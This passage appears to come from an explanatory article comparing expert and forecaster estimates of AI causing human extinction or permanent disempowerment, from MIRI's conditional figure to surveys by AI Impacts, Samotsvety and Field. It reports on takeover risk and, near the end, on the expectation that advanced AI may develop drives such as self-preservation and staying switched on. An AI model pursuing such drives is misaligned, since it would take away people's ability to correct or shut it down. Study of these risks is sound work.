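Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, objected to this kind of confidence in August 2022. He was considering a "nearcast", a scenario in which developers build transformative AI soon, in a world much like today's. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. The online list misleadingly records this as Karnofsky's own P(doom), "10–90%". He gave the range of estimates he considered reasonable if that scenario happened, and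 didn't say where in the range his own estimate lay.

The best reply seems to be one that Christiano's commenter made in 2023, though it wasn't addressed to Karnofsky. The commenter multiplied two probabilities. The first was the chance of disaster if governments and companies fail to respond adequately, which the commenter put above 95%, reasoning that building a very powerful AI looks somewhat easier than aligning one. The second was the chance that they do fail, which the commenter was pessimistic about but reluctant to put a number on. Someone can therefore be quite unsure about the overall outcome while being very confident about the technical problem.

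This reply applies to most of MIRI's figures, since someone who gives 95% if there is no adequate response can still have an overall estimate well inside Karnofsky's range. It doesn't apply to the two MIRI researchers who answered 96% and 98% in 2021, because that survey didn't ask them to assume a failed response. The reply also relies on confidence that the problem will be real and hard to fix, and Christiano said he had little sympathy for that confidence or for confidence that it won't be.

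In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave one reason for doubt. He asked which will come first, an AI that can kill everyone despite human resistance, or imperfectly aligned AIs clever enough to work out how to prevent that, given all the computing power, data and human help they want. He thought the helpful AIs would come first. Giving a figure above 90% requires confidence, which may be justified, that they will come too late or won't be trustworthy or useful enough when they arrive.

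Karnofsky's lower limit excludes far more people than his upper one. According to Field, only about 40% of respondents to a large AI Impacts survey gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10%.

### Surveys and forecasting groups

Journalists still quote the 2023 AI Impacts survey more than any other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and got answers from 2,778, or about 14%. Harlan Stewart, who later joined MIRI, was one of the organisers. The organisers asked for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For the next 100 years, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The mean is nearly three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

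Some researchers invited by AI Impacts disliked its survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, complaining that several questions told respondents to assume someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered but regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the project, replied that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers worry about this. If sceptics such as Dietterich were more likely to decline, the median for the whole field may be lower than 5%.

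The 5% isn't directly comparable with MIRI's conditional claim, because it also reflects the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within a century. The assumption that Dietterich disliked would have made the comparison easier. A researcher could agree with MIRI that superintelligence would be 90% likely to kill everyone and still answer 5%, if they thought it had only a 5.6% chance of being built in that time.

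But few respondents can have reasoned that way. Field cites 2061 as the median date by which experts in AI Impacts' surveys expected AI to exceed human performance. If someone thinks such AI has at least a 50% chance of arriving within the century, and gives catastrophe a 5% chance, they can put the risk at no more than 10% if the AI arrives (0.05 / 0.50). So assuming the AI arrives might double the typical estimate, but it can't raise it to near 90%.

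People who work on existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026, attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people in that field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or higher. The median is almost the same as the 26% that people at organisations other than MIRI gave in 2021 to Bensinger's second question, though that question was worded differently.

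One critic argued that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their outlook and then had them read memos by prominent people who shared it. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading much. Either way, people who don't consider AI dangerous are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk, so the 25% comes from a worried part of the field.

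Several respondents also separated the two events in the question. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and pointed out that disempowerment need not make the future bad.

Forecasters with good records on other subjects disagree as well. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 38% probability of existential catastrophe from AI if somebody develops AGI by 2070. Of all forecasting groups' estimates, this is the most comparable to MIRI's conditional claim, and MIRI's odds at 90% are about 15 times as high. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered extinction from AI between 2023 and 2100. The middle 90% of answers from experts and top forecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered zero, so no single average could represent the group.

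| Group | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 59 summit attendees (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Samotsvety (2022) | Existential catastrophe from AI | None | AGI by 2070 | 38% |
| MIRI's research leadership (2025) | Human extinction | None | No aggressive policy response in the near term | Over 90% |

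The wider event in the first three rows includes cases in which people survive, which should raise those estimates compared with MIRI's, but the missing conditions should lower them. For example, a summit attendee who accepted MIRI's 90% and still answered 25% would have to believe there was about a 72% chance (1 − 0.25 / 0.90) that something removes the danger before 2100, such as a worldwide ban or a breakthrough in alignment. Failure to build the technology by then is unlikely to be the reason, because the median attendee gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. Some attendees may be that hopeful about politics or research, but more of them probably think superintelligence built in roughly the present way is less deadly than MIRI does.

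Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland more recently polled 272 experts on the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The estimates charted by Axios ranged from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. They don't help with this comparison because "catastrophic harm" must include events far milder than extinction if false information can cause it.

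Field tried to find out why experts disagree instead of collecting more probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that people can always turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

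The answers show why a conditional claim like MIRI's can leave people unmoved. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined, following Bensinger, as AI that is better at science and technology than the best human scientists. To someone who thinks present methods can't produce AGI, a claim about what would happen if they did may seem irrelevant. That view was easier to hold when Field ran the survey than it is in late 2026, after AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

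Field puts more emphasis on knowledge. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. It refers to the tendency of AIs with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and MIRI's argument depends on it. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. It is also unclear whether familiarity causes the opinion, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

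Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Participants' opinions barely changed, whichever text they read.
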